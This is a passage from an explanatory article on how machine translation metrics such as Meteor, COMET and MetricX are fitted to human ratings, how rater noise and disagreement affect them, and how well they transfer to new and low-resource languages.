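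Denkowski and Lavie describe the word-order penalty as harshest for HTER and slightest for rankings. At this fragmentation the formula gives the reverse, because a larger β shrinks the penalty. Both HTER versions penalise no more than the ranking versions until fragmentation passes 0.66.

The next table shows how well each version agreed with each set of ratings. For adequacy and HTER, the figures are segment-level Pearson correlations. Some HTER correlations are negative because HTER counts errors, but the table omits the minus signs. For rankings, the figures are the share of human pairwise choices that the metric reproduced. Bold marks a version tested on the data it was fitted to.

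| Metric | Adequacy 2008 | Adequacy 2009 | Rankings 2008 | Rankings 2009 | HTER phase 2 | HTER phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.504 | 0.533 | – | 0.510 | 0.545 | 0.489 |
| TER | 0.439 | 0.516 | – | 0.450 | 0.592 | 0.515 |
| Earlier Meteor | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.512 | 0.490 | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| Fitted to adequacy 2008 | **0.620** | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.590 |
| Fitted to adequacy 2009 | 0.612 | **0.630** | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.636 | 0.589 |
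| Fitted to rankings 2008 | 0.598 | 0.626 | **0.643** | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.573 |
| Fitted to rankings 2009 | 0.601 | 0.624 | 0.635 | **0.629** | 0.628 | 0.578 |
| Fitted to HTER phase 2 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.632 | 0.615 | **0.640** | 0.596 |
| Fitted to HTER phase 3 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.638 | **0.600** |

In each column, the worst version of Meteor-Next scores only 0.012 to 0.027 below the version fitted to that data. The fitted version leads BLEU by about 0.10 to 0.12, so using the worst version loses between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

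Even this overstates how much agreement is lost by fitting to the wrong kind of rating, because the bold figures measure agreement on the same data used for fitting. A fairer baseline is the version fitted to the same kind of rating from the other year. It falls 0.006 short of the bold figure on average, compared with 0.011 for versions fitted to a different kind of rating, so the kind of rating accounts for a loss of about 0.005. These averages are rough, since they mix correlations with proportions. In three of the six columns, at least one version fitted to a different kind of rating beats the one fitted to the same kind. On the 2008 adequacy scores, for example, the HTER phase 2 version gets 0.616 and the 2009 adequacy version gets 0.612.

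Meteor-Next's lead over BLEU on the 2009 rankings may be partly an artefact of how equal scores were counted. BLEU's 0.510 and the earlier Meteor's 0.490 are about what guessing would give, which is odd for metrics that do much better on the other ratings. Callison-Burch (2009), in *WMT09 shared evaluation task results*, counted a metric as right only if it scored the preferred output higher, so giving both outputs the same score counted as an error. If Denkowski and Lavie took the baselines from those results but handled equal scores differently for Meteor-Next, the reported gap is too large. The adequacy and HTER columns don't have this problem, and they show a similar lead.

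The kind of rating matters more when we compare metrics with different designs. BLEU beats TER on both adequacy datasets but loses to it on both HTER datasets, by up to 0.047. TER has an advantage there because the HTER scores are themselves computed with TER.

The choice of parameters also matters when two metrics are close. On HTER phase 2, Meteor-Next's lead over the earlier Meteor is 0.015 with its own parameters but only 0.003 with those fitted to the 2009 rankings. A developer using unsuitable parameters could easily conclude that the new matching added little.

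In another experiment, Denkowski and Lavie compared three sets of parameters in the same older metric, Meteor 0.7. They fitted one set to HTER scores for 10,838 segments and tested it on 2,245 segments from the next phase of GALE. The correlation was 0.574, compared with 0.573 for the existing adequacy-and-fluency parameters and 0.561 for the ranking parameters. Fitting to post-editing data had therefore improved the correlation by only 0.001 over parameters fitted to adequacy and fluency. Moving to Meteor-Next, which has better alignment and paraphrase matching, raised it to 0.600.

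### Why was so little lost?

Agreement seems to have a flat optimum, meaning that it changes little over a wide range of parameter values around the best ones. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so for a small change d in a parameter θ,

Agr(θ* + d) ≈ Agr(θ*) − ½kd²,

where k measures how sharply the peak curves. If k is small, d can be large before the loss is noticeable.

We can see why the peak is flat for α by rewriting Meteor's Fmean. Suppose an output of t words shares m matched words with a reference of r words, and every match has full weight. With precision m/t and recall m/r, the formula simplifies to

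Fmean = m / (αr + (1 − α)t).

α only determines whether to divide the matches by the reference's length, the output's length or a value in between. If the two lengths are equal, α has no effect.

Suppose the reference has 25 words and two systems produce outputs of 23 and 27 words. If both outputs have 18 matches, the shorter one scores higher at α = 0.60 (0.74 against 0.70) and at α = 0.95 (0.723 against 0.717). If the shorter one has 18 matches and the longer one has 20, the longer one scores higher at both settings. The choice of α changes the order only if the longer one has exactly 19. Most pairs of outputs will not be that close, so the two settings will usually give the same ranking.

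The peak is flat partly because of the translations. In the flight example, the outputs have four and nine words for a six-word reference, so α makes a large difference. If systems often dropped half a sentence or added long explanations, the parameters would matter more, and values fitted to outputs without these problems could do badly.

Some parameters may also have almost no effect on agreement with human ratings. When Snover and colleagues removed the paraphrase probability from TER-Plus, so that w₂ and w₃ no longer affected the score, the segment-level correlation with adequacy on their test data stayed at 0.787.

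### Why are rankings poor data for fitting?

The ranking versions transferred worst, with the two lowest correlations of the six versions on the 2008 adequacy scores and on both HTER datasets. Their parameters were also unstable, as α and the stem weight each changed by 0.20 in a year. In the adequacy versions, α changed by the same amount, but the stem weight did not change.

Denkowski and Lavie blame sets of nearly identical translations. If several outputs differ only in the form of one word, a metric can reproduce their ranking only by treating that difference as important, so the best weight for stem matches may be zero. If they differ only in word order, the penalty may get most of the weight. Features that all the outputs share, including serious errors, don't affect the ranking, so they can be ignored in tuning. Next year's outputs will differ in other small ways, and those parameters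 won't help to rank them.

Rankings also don't reflect how hard each sentence is to translate, as the other ratings do. After Callison-Burch posted the WMT 2009 results to a mailing list, Matthew Snover replied that metrics might get most of their segment-level correlation from recognising difficult segments. Every system does badly on a hard sentence, so a metric can correlate well with pooled adequacy scores without being good at comparing translations of the same sentence. Rankings only compare translations of the same sentence, so if Snover's informal remark was right, they give the parameter search a much weaker signal.

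Some judgements also provide no usable data. Denkowski and Lavie had to discard ties because most metrics almost never give two outputs the same score. Conflicting choices cancel each other out. Adding raters makes an average adequacy score more reliable, but it also increases the chance that someone will contradict an existing ranking.

The high recall weight may reflect the systems more than the raters. Developers had tuned most of these systems to BLEU, which is based on precision. Denkowski and Lavie reason that the outputs were therefore more likely to differ in recall, which made recall more useful for telling them apart. If so, tuning to rankings of systems built differently could produce a lower α, even with the same raters.

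### How far does the result reach?

All six datasets contain translations into English by systems of roughly the same generation. Each kind of rating has only two datasets, from consecutive years or phases. The matrix therefore provides little evidence about how a metric fitted today would perform on very different translations in ten years.

Denkowski and Lavie don't give confidence intervals for the matrix either. In their Meteor 0.7 experiment, a difference of 0.026 was significant in a bootstrap test, but many of the differences in the matrix are under 0.005. Every version is close to the others and well above BLEU on adequacy and HTER. The exact order of the versions is much less certain, and so is Denkowski and Lavie's conclusion that HTER is the best rating to fit to.

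A year later, Denkowski and Lavie repeated part of the experiment with Meteor 1.3, which adds a parameter, δ, for content words. They fitted it to one year or phase and tested it on the other. This table shows how far each result fell below the result of the version fitted to the test data.

| Tested on | Loss, previous version | Loss, Meteor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy 2008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Adequacy 2009 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
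| HTER phase 2 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| HTER phase 3 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

On adequacy, Meteor 1.3 still did better than the previous version on the data it was not fitted to, despite the larger loss in 2009. On HTER, the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.625 on phase 2 and from 0.596 to 0.594 on phase 3, making HTER the least stable target when it had previously been the most stable.

Denkowski and Lavie attribute this to a mismatch between the metric and the rating. TER counts a missing "the" and a missing "flight" as one edit each, so HTER scores contain no direct information about how much more a content word should matter than a function word. The search still chose a value for δ, which could therefore reflect chance patterns in the data.

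## Would other raters have produced a different metric?

When developers fit a metric to human ratings, they fit it to the opinions of particular people, who often disagree. Some of this disagreement is random, since the same person might score a translation differently on another day, and this makes the best parameters harder to find. Raters can also disagree systematically, for example if one cares more about style than another, which can change which parameters are best.

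### How often do raters agree?

The kappa figures given earlier for WMT 2007 come from Cohen's formula,

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of cases in which the raters agree and P(E) is the share in which they would agree by chance. Denkowski and Lavie also give the figures for one person rating the same translation twice.

| Rating | Chance agreement | Two raters agree | Kappa | One rater agrees with self | Kappa |
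|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Ranking | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Raters repeated their own adequacy score only 57% of the time, so much of the disagreement between raters is random. But they matched another rater's score only 38% of the time, which suggests that raters also apply different standards.

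These kappas are rough because we calculated chance agreement as if raters used all five scores, or all three outcomes of a comparison, equally often. If most scores were 3s and 4s, chance agreement would be higher. If it were 0.28, for example, the kappa for adequacy would be 0.14 rather than 0.23. But this kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5, so ratings with a low kappa can still contain a lot of information.

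### The ceiling that noise sets

Suppose a rating h is the sum of t, the score that a large pool of raters would give on average, and e, one rater's random error. The reliability ρ is the share of the variance in h that comes from t. If the errors are unrelated to both t and the metric's scores m, they add to the variance of h but not to its covariance with m. Therefore

r(m, h) = r(m, t) × √ρ.

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would have an observed correlation with them of only 0.71, and a metric whose true correlation is 0.80 would have an observed correlation of 0.57. Averaging the scores of k raters, each with reliability ρ, raises the reliability to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With three such raters the reliability is 0.75, which raises the maximum observed correlation to 0.87.

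A metric's correlation with human ratings can fall on a new dataset just because the new ratings are noisier. It can also rise because the raters were more careful, which makes an old metric look improved.

According to the formula, random noise multiplies the correlation by √ρ at every parameter setting, so the peak stays in the same place but becomes lower and flatter. Developers with unlimited data would still find the same parameters, but a flatter peak is easier to miss when data are limited.

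This no longer holds if the raters' errors are related to something the metric measures. If hurried raters favour word-for-word translations, for example, the search will reward word-for-word translations too, and more ratings from the same people won't correct the bias.

### What normalisation removes

One systematic difference is easy to reduce. Raters vary in how harsh they are and how much of the scale they use, so researchers often replace each rating h with

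z = (h − h̄ᵣ) / sᵣ,

where h̄ᵣ and sᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. If a harsh rater gives three translations 20, 40 and 60 and a lenient one gives them 70, 80 and 90, both sets become −1, 0 and 1.

In Banerjee and Lavie's test, normalising the ratings raised Meteor's correlation with them from 0.347 to 0.403. If the normalisation removed only variation unrelated to quality, the ceiling formula implies that this variation made up about a quarter of the variance in the ratings.

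Normalising can also change which system ranks first. In WMT's 2020 evaluation of Chinese–English translation, the raw averages of eight machine systems were within 1.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale. After normalisation, DeepMind's system fell from first to sixth, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the same eight systems with MQM, so we can check the two orders against those ratings. By our count from their published averages, the raw scores put 9 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as the professionals did, and the normalised scores put 18. For seven English–German systems, normalising raises the count only from 12 to 14 of 21 pairs.

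If some raters happen to see better translations than others, normalisation removes a real difference in quality, because it subtracts those raters' higher average. This could have happened in 2020, when WMT's raters scored different documents for different systems.

Normalisation also can't make raters care about the same things. Six professionals did the Chinese–English MQM ratings, and each did about the same amount of work and rated equal numbers of segments from every system. The harshest gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient, a difference that normalisation would largely remove. But fluency errors made up 21% of one rater's penalty points and only 9% to 11% of the others'. Rescaling a rater's scores leaves these shares unchanged, so a metric fitted to that one rater could still learn to penalise fluency errors more heavily.

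### Experts and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues' study is a good test of what happens when the raters change, because they collected several sets of ratings for the same translations. They took 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments from WMT 2020, each with ten translations, including two or three by people. Crowd workers gave each segment one rating from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair gave each segment three ratings on the same scale. A separate group of six professionals marked errors with MQM, also three times per segment.

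The next table, calculated from the published system averages, shows how many pairs of systems each set of ratings orders the same way as MQM. Each comparison covers 45 pairs, except the WMT comparison for translation into English, which covers 36 because WMT had no score for one of the human translations.

| Ratings | Raters | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | Researchers and translators (German); crowd (English) | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
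| Crowd, 0 to 6 | Crowd | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professional, 0 to 6 | Professional translators | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, one tie |

The two groups of professionals almost completely agree, although they used different methods and shared no members. The crowd workers used the same scale as one of these groups but ordered many more Chinese–English pairs differently. Changing the raters therefore seems to matter more than changing the method, at least for ranking whole systems. Part of the gap may be noise, since the crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three.

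For English–German, WMT's researchers and translators agreed with MQM less than the crowd did. WMT had fewer than one usable rating for every two segments, and each system's score came from a different selection of documents, so the lower agreement doesn't show that the researchers and translators were worse judges.

The professionals agreed much less on single segments, where the Kendall correlation between their 0-to-6 ratings and MQM was only about 0.5. MQM experts also disagreed with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between them of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which was still better than with simpler rating methods.

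Chinese–English systems were also harder to rank. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data takes 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

One disagreement between the raters looks systematic. It concerns a German translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased as much as possible. Professionals using either method ranked it third, behind the two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. The crowd ranked it fifth, and WMT's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues take this to support the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check. A metric fitted to such ratings would favour literal translations whether or not they were better.

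### Which metrics gained from expert ratings?

Freitag and colleagues also tested the metrics entered at WMT 2020 against both the original ratings and MQM. The results are average Kendall correlations on machine translations. The baselines are BLEU, chrF, TER and close variants.

| Metrics | German, WMT | German, MQM | English, WMT | English, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, system level | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.443 |
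| Baselines, system level | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| All, segment level | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.298 |

On average, the metrics agreed better with the experts than with the original ratings, as we would expect if the original ratings were noisier. Almost all the metrics also agreed with MQM better than the WMT ratings did. Even a metric fitted to crowd ratings can do this, because fitting to many ratings averages out their random errors.

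The exception is the Chinese–English baselines, which did better than average against the crowd and worse than average against the experts. Changing the raters would therefore change the advice about which kind of metric to use. With eight systems, though, the drop from 0.514 to 0.343 is only two or three more misordered pairs. Metrics that measure more than surface wording generally did somewhat better under MQM, but not consistently, and chrF, a surface metric, reached 0.8 for English–German.

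Agreement dropped sharply when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the systems being ranked. For English–German, the average correlation with MQM fell from 0.637 to 0.123. The experts clearly preferred the human translations, but the metrics mostly failed to score them higher.

### A second rater for the same translations

WMT's 2025 data allows a cleaner comparison because most translations have two independent ESA ratings. Lavie and colleagues used the first set of ratings for their main results and also published each metric's agreement with the second. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover the 12 language pairs that have both sets and a reference translation. YiSi-1 uses a language model to compare word meanings and, like chrF, is not fitted to ratings. COMET-22 and MetricX-25 are trained metrics.

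| Metric | Segment level, first set | Segment level, second set | System level, first set | System level, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| chrF | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| COMET-22 | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.697 | 0.703 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.490 | 0.496 | 0.839 | 0.841 |

The averages barely change, so the surprisingly good results of the untrained metrics that year were not due to one odd set of raters.

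Results for single language pairs are less stable. For English–Japanese, YiSi-1's system-level lead over COMET-22 shrinks from 0.374 with the first set of ratings to 0.158 with the second. For English–Chinese, MetricX-25 is 0.073 ahead of YiSi-1 with the first set and 0.050 behind with the second, so a developer with only one set of ratings for that pair could have chosen either metric, depending on the set.

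English–Maasai is a more extreme case. With the first set, the metrics' segment-level scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.555, but with the second set every metric scored exactly 0.673, including one that doesn't use the translation. The segment-level measure gives credit for predicting ties, and the second set probably has equal scores for about two thirds of the pairs, so no metric could do better than predicting a tie for every pair.

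This comparison mainly measures how much results vary between similar raters. Professional annotators produced the ratings (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), and both sets followed the same instructions. The comparison also keeps the metrics fixed and changes only the ratings used to test them. Measuring how much the raters shape a metric would require fitting the same metric separately to each set of ratings and comparing the results.

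### Do metrics agree with raters as well as other raters do?

With two sets of ratings, researchers can treat one as the target and score the other as if it came from a metric. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did this with several years of WMT data in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* To keep the comparison independent, they used segments that separate sets of raters had annotated. They found that people were not consistently better than metrics, and that the best metrics often ranked level with the human raters or above them. They nevertheless advise caution about concluding that metrics have reached human parity.

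The ceiling formula helps interpret such a result. If two raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals their reliability, ρ, because both sets of errors lower it. At a reliability of 0.5, a second rater used as a metric would score 0.50, while a metric with a true correlation of 0.80 would score 0.57. That metric predicts the pool's average opinion better than one rater does, but the average of three raters would predict it better still, with a true correlation of 0.87.

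The pool's average opinion can also be wrong. If the raters and the metric both prefer literal translations, the metric scores higher for agreeing with them, while a more perceptive rater scores lower for disagreeing. The segment-level correlation of 0.5 between Freitag and colleagues' two groups of professionals suggests that a person who follows different instructions can also score poorly when evaluated as a metric.

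Average agreement can hide large differences on particular kinds of error. Lavie and colleagues tested how well the second rater and the metrics identified catastrophic translations, defined as those the first rater scored below 10 out of 100. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Translation from English into | Second rater | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
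| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

The second rater did much better on Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where some systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. Even the 84% for Arabic is not that impressive, since the metric that doesn't use the translation got 76%. For Russian, the two raters hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so we can learn little about a metric from a low score there.

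### What does an average of different raters represent?

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues re-examined a 2018 finding that machines had matched professional translators on Chinese–English news. They found that the human translations had significantly fewer errors, and that perceived quality depended partly on who the raters were. When groups of raters have different preferences, averaging their scores doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate judgement.

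In this invented example, one group of raters prefers literal translations and another prefers free ones.

| Translation | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal mix | 70% group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 90 | 60 | 75 | 81 |
| In between | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Free | 60 | 90 | 75 | 69 |

A metric that perfectly predicts the equal mix would rank the in-between translation first, although neither group does. If 70% of the raters come from group 1, the literal translation ranks first. Normalising the scores wouldn't change this, because both groups' scores have the same mean and spread.

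A metric fitted to such an average is a compromise between kinds of raters, weighted by how many of each the developers happened to recruit. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would make the average more precise but would not change which group it favours.

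## Do fitted metrics carry over to new languages?

Developers can refit a metric to ratings in a new language if they have them. Otherwise, they have to use values fitted to other languages. Meteor's developers tried both approaches.

### Separate values for each language

In 2007 Lavie and Agarwal fitted Meteor separately to French, German and Spanish, using 729, 756 and 1,201 judgements of translations from English. The new parameter values gave higher correlations with human judgements than the English ones, but these were measured on the data used for fitting because there were no other ratings to test on. Some of the values look unreliable. The French γ was 1.0, the highest the formula allows, so the search had reached its upper limit. The best Spanish α was 0.95 for adequacy and 0.62 for fluency.

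A year later, Agarwal and Lavie refitted the metric to rankings. The German word-order penalty changed from β = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 (the values for adequacy) to β = 3 and γ = 0.15. The table shows the effect on two outputs with the same precision and recall and 20 matched words each. The matches form 6 chunks in one output and 10 in the other. The figures, calculated from Meteor's formula, show how much lower the more scrambled output (10 chunks) scores. The last column uses the values that Denkowski and Lavie listed in 2014 for later versions of the metric.

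| Language | 2007, adequacy (β, γ) | 2008, rankings (β, γ) | Later versions (β, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% (1.0, 0.21) | 10% (0.5, 0.45) | 10% (0.2, 0.60) |
| French | 35% (0.5, 1.00) | 13% (0.5, 0.55) | 13% (1.4, 0.60) |
| German | 14% (0.5, 0.60) | 1% (3.0, 0.15) | 13% (1.0, 0.55) |
| Spanish | 25% (1.0, 0.90) | 13% (0.5, 0.55) | 11% (1.3, 0.50) |

The parameters interact, so their values can change much more than the metric does. The French β nearly triples between the last two columns, but the loss stays at 13%. Most of the change for German came from γ. The large increase in the German β had little effect because, with γ at 0.15, the whole penalty is so small that raising β from 0.5 to 3 lowers the loss only from 3% to 1%.

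The switch from adequacy to rankings may explain part of the change, since the French and Spanish losses fell and the English loss rose, leaving all three between 10% and 13%. But the switch applied to all four languages, so it can't explain why the loss disappeared only for German.

The remaining explanation is the sample, which for German was 334 ranked sentences from one year's systems. Refitting raised the correlation in cross-validation, so the weak penalty did suit those outputs, but the later German fit went back to 13%. The 2008 values therefore probably reflect that year's data rather than a lasting preference of German readers. A small sample can produce a bad fit but doesn't always, since French had even fewer sentences and no such problem.

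### One set of values for every language

Meteor Universal, released in 2014, was meant for languages with no ratings at all. It needs only parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, which anyone building a translation system at the time already had. From this text it counts frequent words to get a list of function words, and it extracts paraphrases by translating phrases into another language and back:

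P(e₂ | e₁) = Σ_f P(f | e₁) × P(e₂ | f).

If "put off" becomes the German "verschieben" with probability 0.5, and "verschieben" becomes "postpone" with probability 0.4, this route adds 0.2 to the probability that "postpone" paraphrases "put off".

To set the parameters, Denkowski and Lavie pooled 101,099 pairwise choices from WMT's 2012 rankings. These covered translation between English and each of Czech, French, German and Spanish, in both directions, with between 9,796 and 18,805 choices per direction. They then chose the single set of values that gave the highest Kendall correlation over the whole pool. These were α = 0.70, β = 1.40, γ = 0.30 and δ = 0.70, with a weight of 0.60 for paraphrases.

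Pooling steadies the fit because a quirk in one direction has to compete with seven others. Suppose agreement in direction l falls away from its peak θₗ as ½kₗ(θ − θₗ)², where kₗ is the sharpness of the peak, and that the direction supplies a share wₗ of the choices. The pooled peak is then

θ̄ = Σ wₗkₗθₗ / Σ wₗkₗ.

With eight equal directions, an accidental shift of 0.4 in one peak moves the pooled value by only 0.05. Directions with sharp peaks also have more influence on the pooled value, while those with flat peaks lose little when it differs from their own peak. More ratings in a single language would also reduce the random noise, but they wouldn't average out the peculiarities of that language or its systems.

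The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations with human rankings. The Hindi figures are from WMT 2014 and the rest from 2013.

| Target language | Dedicated Meteor | Meteor Universal | BLEU | Language used in fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.124 | Yes |
| Czech | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.044 | Yes |
| German | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.097 | Yes |
| Spanish | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.068 | Yes |
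| French | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.099 | Yes |
| Russian | – | 0.128 | 0.068 | No |
| Hindi | – | 0.264 | 0.227 | No |

In the first five languages, the universal version keeps between 75% and 91% of the dedicated version's lead over BLEU. Denkowski and Lavie point out that these results favour the universal version because its training data included rankings for the same languages. But the dedicated versions could also match word stems and, in English, synonyms, so the parameters may account for only part of the gap between the universal and dedicated versions.

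Meteor Universal beats BLEU on Russian and Hindi, the two best tests of transfer. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pooled parameters from that of paraphrase matching, which BLEU lacks. Testing the English or German parameters on Russian with the same paraphrases would have been useful. They might have done nearly as well as the pooled ones, since Meteor's agreement with human judgements changes little around its best parameter values.

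### Trained metrics where ratings are scarce

Developers build a trained metric such as COMET on an encoder, a neural network that has already learned from unrated text in many languages (about 100 for COMET). They then fit the metric to human ratings in some languages. A language can be missing from the ratings, the encoder's text or both.

In *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing the encoder helps when the training ratings stay the same. They collected ratings for 13 language pairs, most of them involving African languages, and trained versions of COMET on ratings that included no African language. The average segment-level Spearman correlation was 0.344 with COMET's usual encoder and 0.406 with one trained on more text in African languages. For Igbo, it rose from 0.413 to 0.592. A change in the training method raised the average further, to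 0.441, and they named the resulting metric AfriCOMET.

The standard COMET-22 averaged 0.328 on this data, ahead of chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) at 0.277, but its results varied widely between languages. It reached 0.738 for Swahili and only 0.062 for Luo, where chrF++ got 0.279. Every metric did badly on Twi, including AfriCOMET at 0.101.

Adding a small set of African ratings, with only 99 source sentences and one rater per translation, lowered the rank correlations. A much larger set did help. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 63,000 ratings for 13 African language pairs and used most of them to train a new metric. The next table gives the new metric's Spearman correlations for some of the ten test languages. AfriCOMET here is a later version with the same encoder as SSA-COMET, so the difference between them comes mainly from the new ratings.

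| Metric | Hausa | Kikuyu | Luo | Emakhuwa | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.402 | 0.599 | 0.612 | 0.414 | 0.486 |
| COMET-22 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.361 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.622 | 0.543 | 0.378 | 0.555 |
| AfriCOMET | 0.476 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.237 | 0.538 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.502 | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.327 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.471 | 0.735 | 0.782 | 0.487 | 0.625 |

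Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, is the closest example here of a new language for SSA-COMET, because neither its training ratings nor its encoder's training text included the language. Training on ratings from other African languages still helped, but SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++. Gemini, given five rated Emakhuwa translations in its prompt, did better than both.

The chrF++ figures are probably too high. When cleaning the data, Li and colleagues removed translations that raters scored in the top fifth and chrF scored in the bottom fifth, or vice versa. Some of these were surely rating errors, but others may have been good translations worded differently from the reference, which chrF wrongly scores low.

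The columns also shouldn't be compared with each other. Two Hausa raters' scores correlated at 0.48 and two Kikuyu raters' scores at 0.78, so a metric's lower correlation for Hausa may mostly reflect noisier ratings.

Fitting a metric to ratings from related languages doesn't reliably help it on a new one. In *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a version of COMET fitted to ratings in five Indian languages beat the standard versions on most languages left out of its training. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) tested four other languages, Assamese, Kannada, Maithili and Punjabi. An Indian version of COMET averaged slightly below a general one on both reported correlation measures (0.23 against 0.25, and 0.32 against 0.35).

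*Omnilingual MT* (2026) has the broadest recent test, covering 144 translation directions. A language counts as "high" if it has at least 50 million sentences of parallel text, and as "low" otherwise. The figures are average Spearman correlations within a direction, using the best variant of each metric.

| Metric | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.346 | 0.262 |
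| Meteor | 0.382 | 0.371 | 0.340 | 0.265 |
| chrF++ | 0.418 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.389 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| MetricX | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 0.435 |

The trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, have a large lead when both languages are well resourced, but lose most of it when the target language is poorly resourced. A poorly resourced source language reduces the lead much less. chrF++ barely changes. Meteor and BLEU also drop in the last column, perhaps because both match whole words, which works less well in languages where words take many forms.

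The trained metrics do worse partly because some outputs are in the wrong language, which metrics often fail to detect, as the organisers of WMT's 2025 task also found. When the researchers multiplied each score by a language detector's confidence that the output was in the right language, the average correlation of reference-free MetricX rose from 0.370 to 0.419. For chrF++ it fell slightly, from 0.414 to 0.404.

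Results for single languages vary a lot. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, MetricX and COMET did best although neither was tuned on Esperanto ratings, perhaps because Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages. For Bhili, a language of western India, *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) found that chrF++ agreed best with raters, but its Kendall correlation for translation into Bhili was only 0.14 from English and 0.18 from Hindi.

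COMET may fail completely on Fongbe, a language of Benin that is missing from its encoder's training text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared four systems on 2,500 sentences, and COMET ranked them in exactly the reverse order of BLEU. The system with the highest COMET score, 0.432, had the lowest BLEU score, 0.53 out of 100, and the system with the lowest COMET score, 0.356, had the highest BLEU score, 7.18.

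Adjovi and colleagues blame the encoder, which represents different Fongbe sentences almost identically. But they found that it does the same for Hausa, where COMET did rank the weakest system last. The Fongbe references were also poor, and native speakers rated only three of the four systems, on 50 sentences, leaving out the one COMET preferred. The result therefore suggests that COMET may be unreliable for Fongbe, but doesn't show how unreliable.

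### Equal quality, different scores

Apart from those over pooled data, the correlations so far measure how well a metric orders translations into one language. A metric can do this well even if its scale differs between languages. In an example from *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026), raters found no errors in either the Malayalam or the Hindi translation of the same English sentence, but COMET scored the Malayalam 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0.

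*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this more systematically by inserting the same number of major errors, checked by native speakers, into correct translations in nine languages. If scores were comparable, translations with equally many errors would get about the same score in every language. With one error, the standard deviation of COMET's average scores across languages was 2.5% of their mean, and with five errors it was 7.6%. For xCOMET, it rose from 10% to 29%. These percentages depend on where a metric's scale starts, so they are better for comparing quality levels within one metric than for comparing metrics with each other.

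The growing spread means that the languages differ in how fast scores fall, as well as in where they start. This affects averages over languages. Suppose the score in language l is aₗ + bₗq, where q is the true quality. If two systems cover the same languages, the offsets aₗ cancel when we compare their averages, but the slopes bₗ still affect the result. In an invented example, the score is 50 + 0.4q in language 1 and 20 + 0.8q in language 2, so the same gain in quality raises the score twice as much in language 2.

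| System | Quality, language 1 | Quality, language 2 | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 77 |
| Y | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 79 |

The metric ranks the systems correctly in each language, but its average across languages ranks the worse system higher, because language 2 has the steeper slope and so influences the average more.

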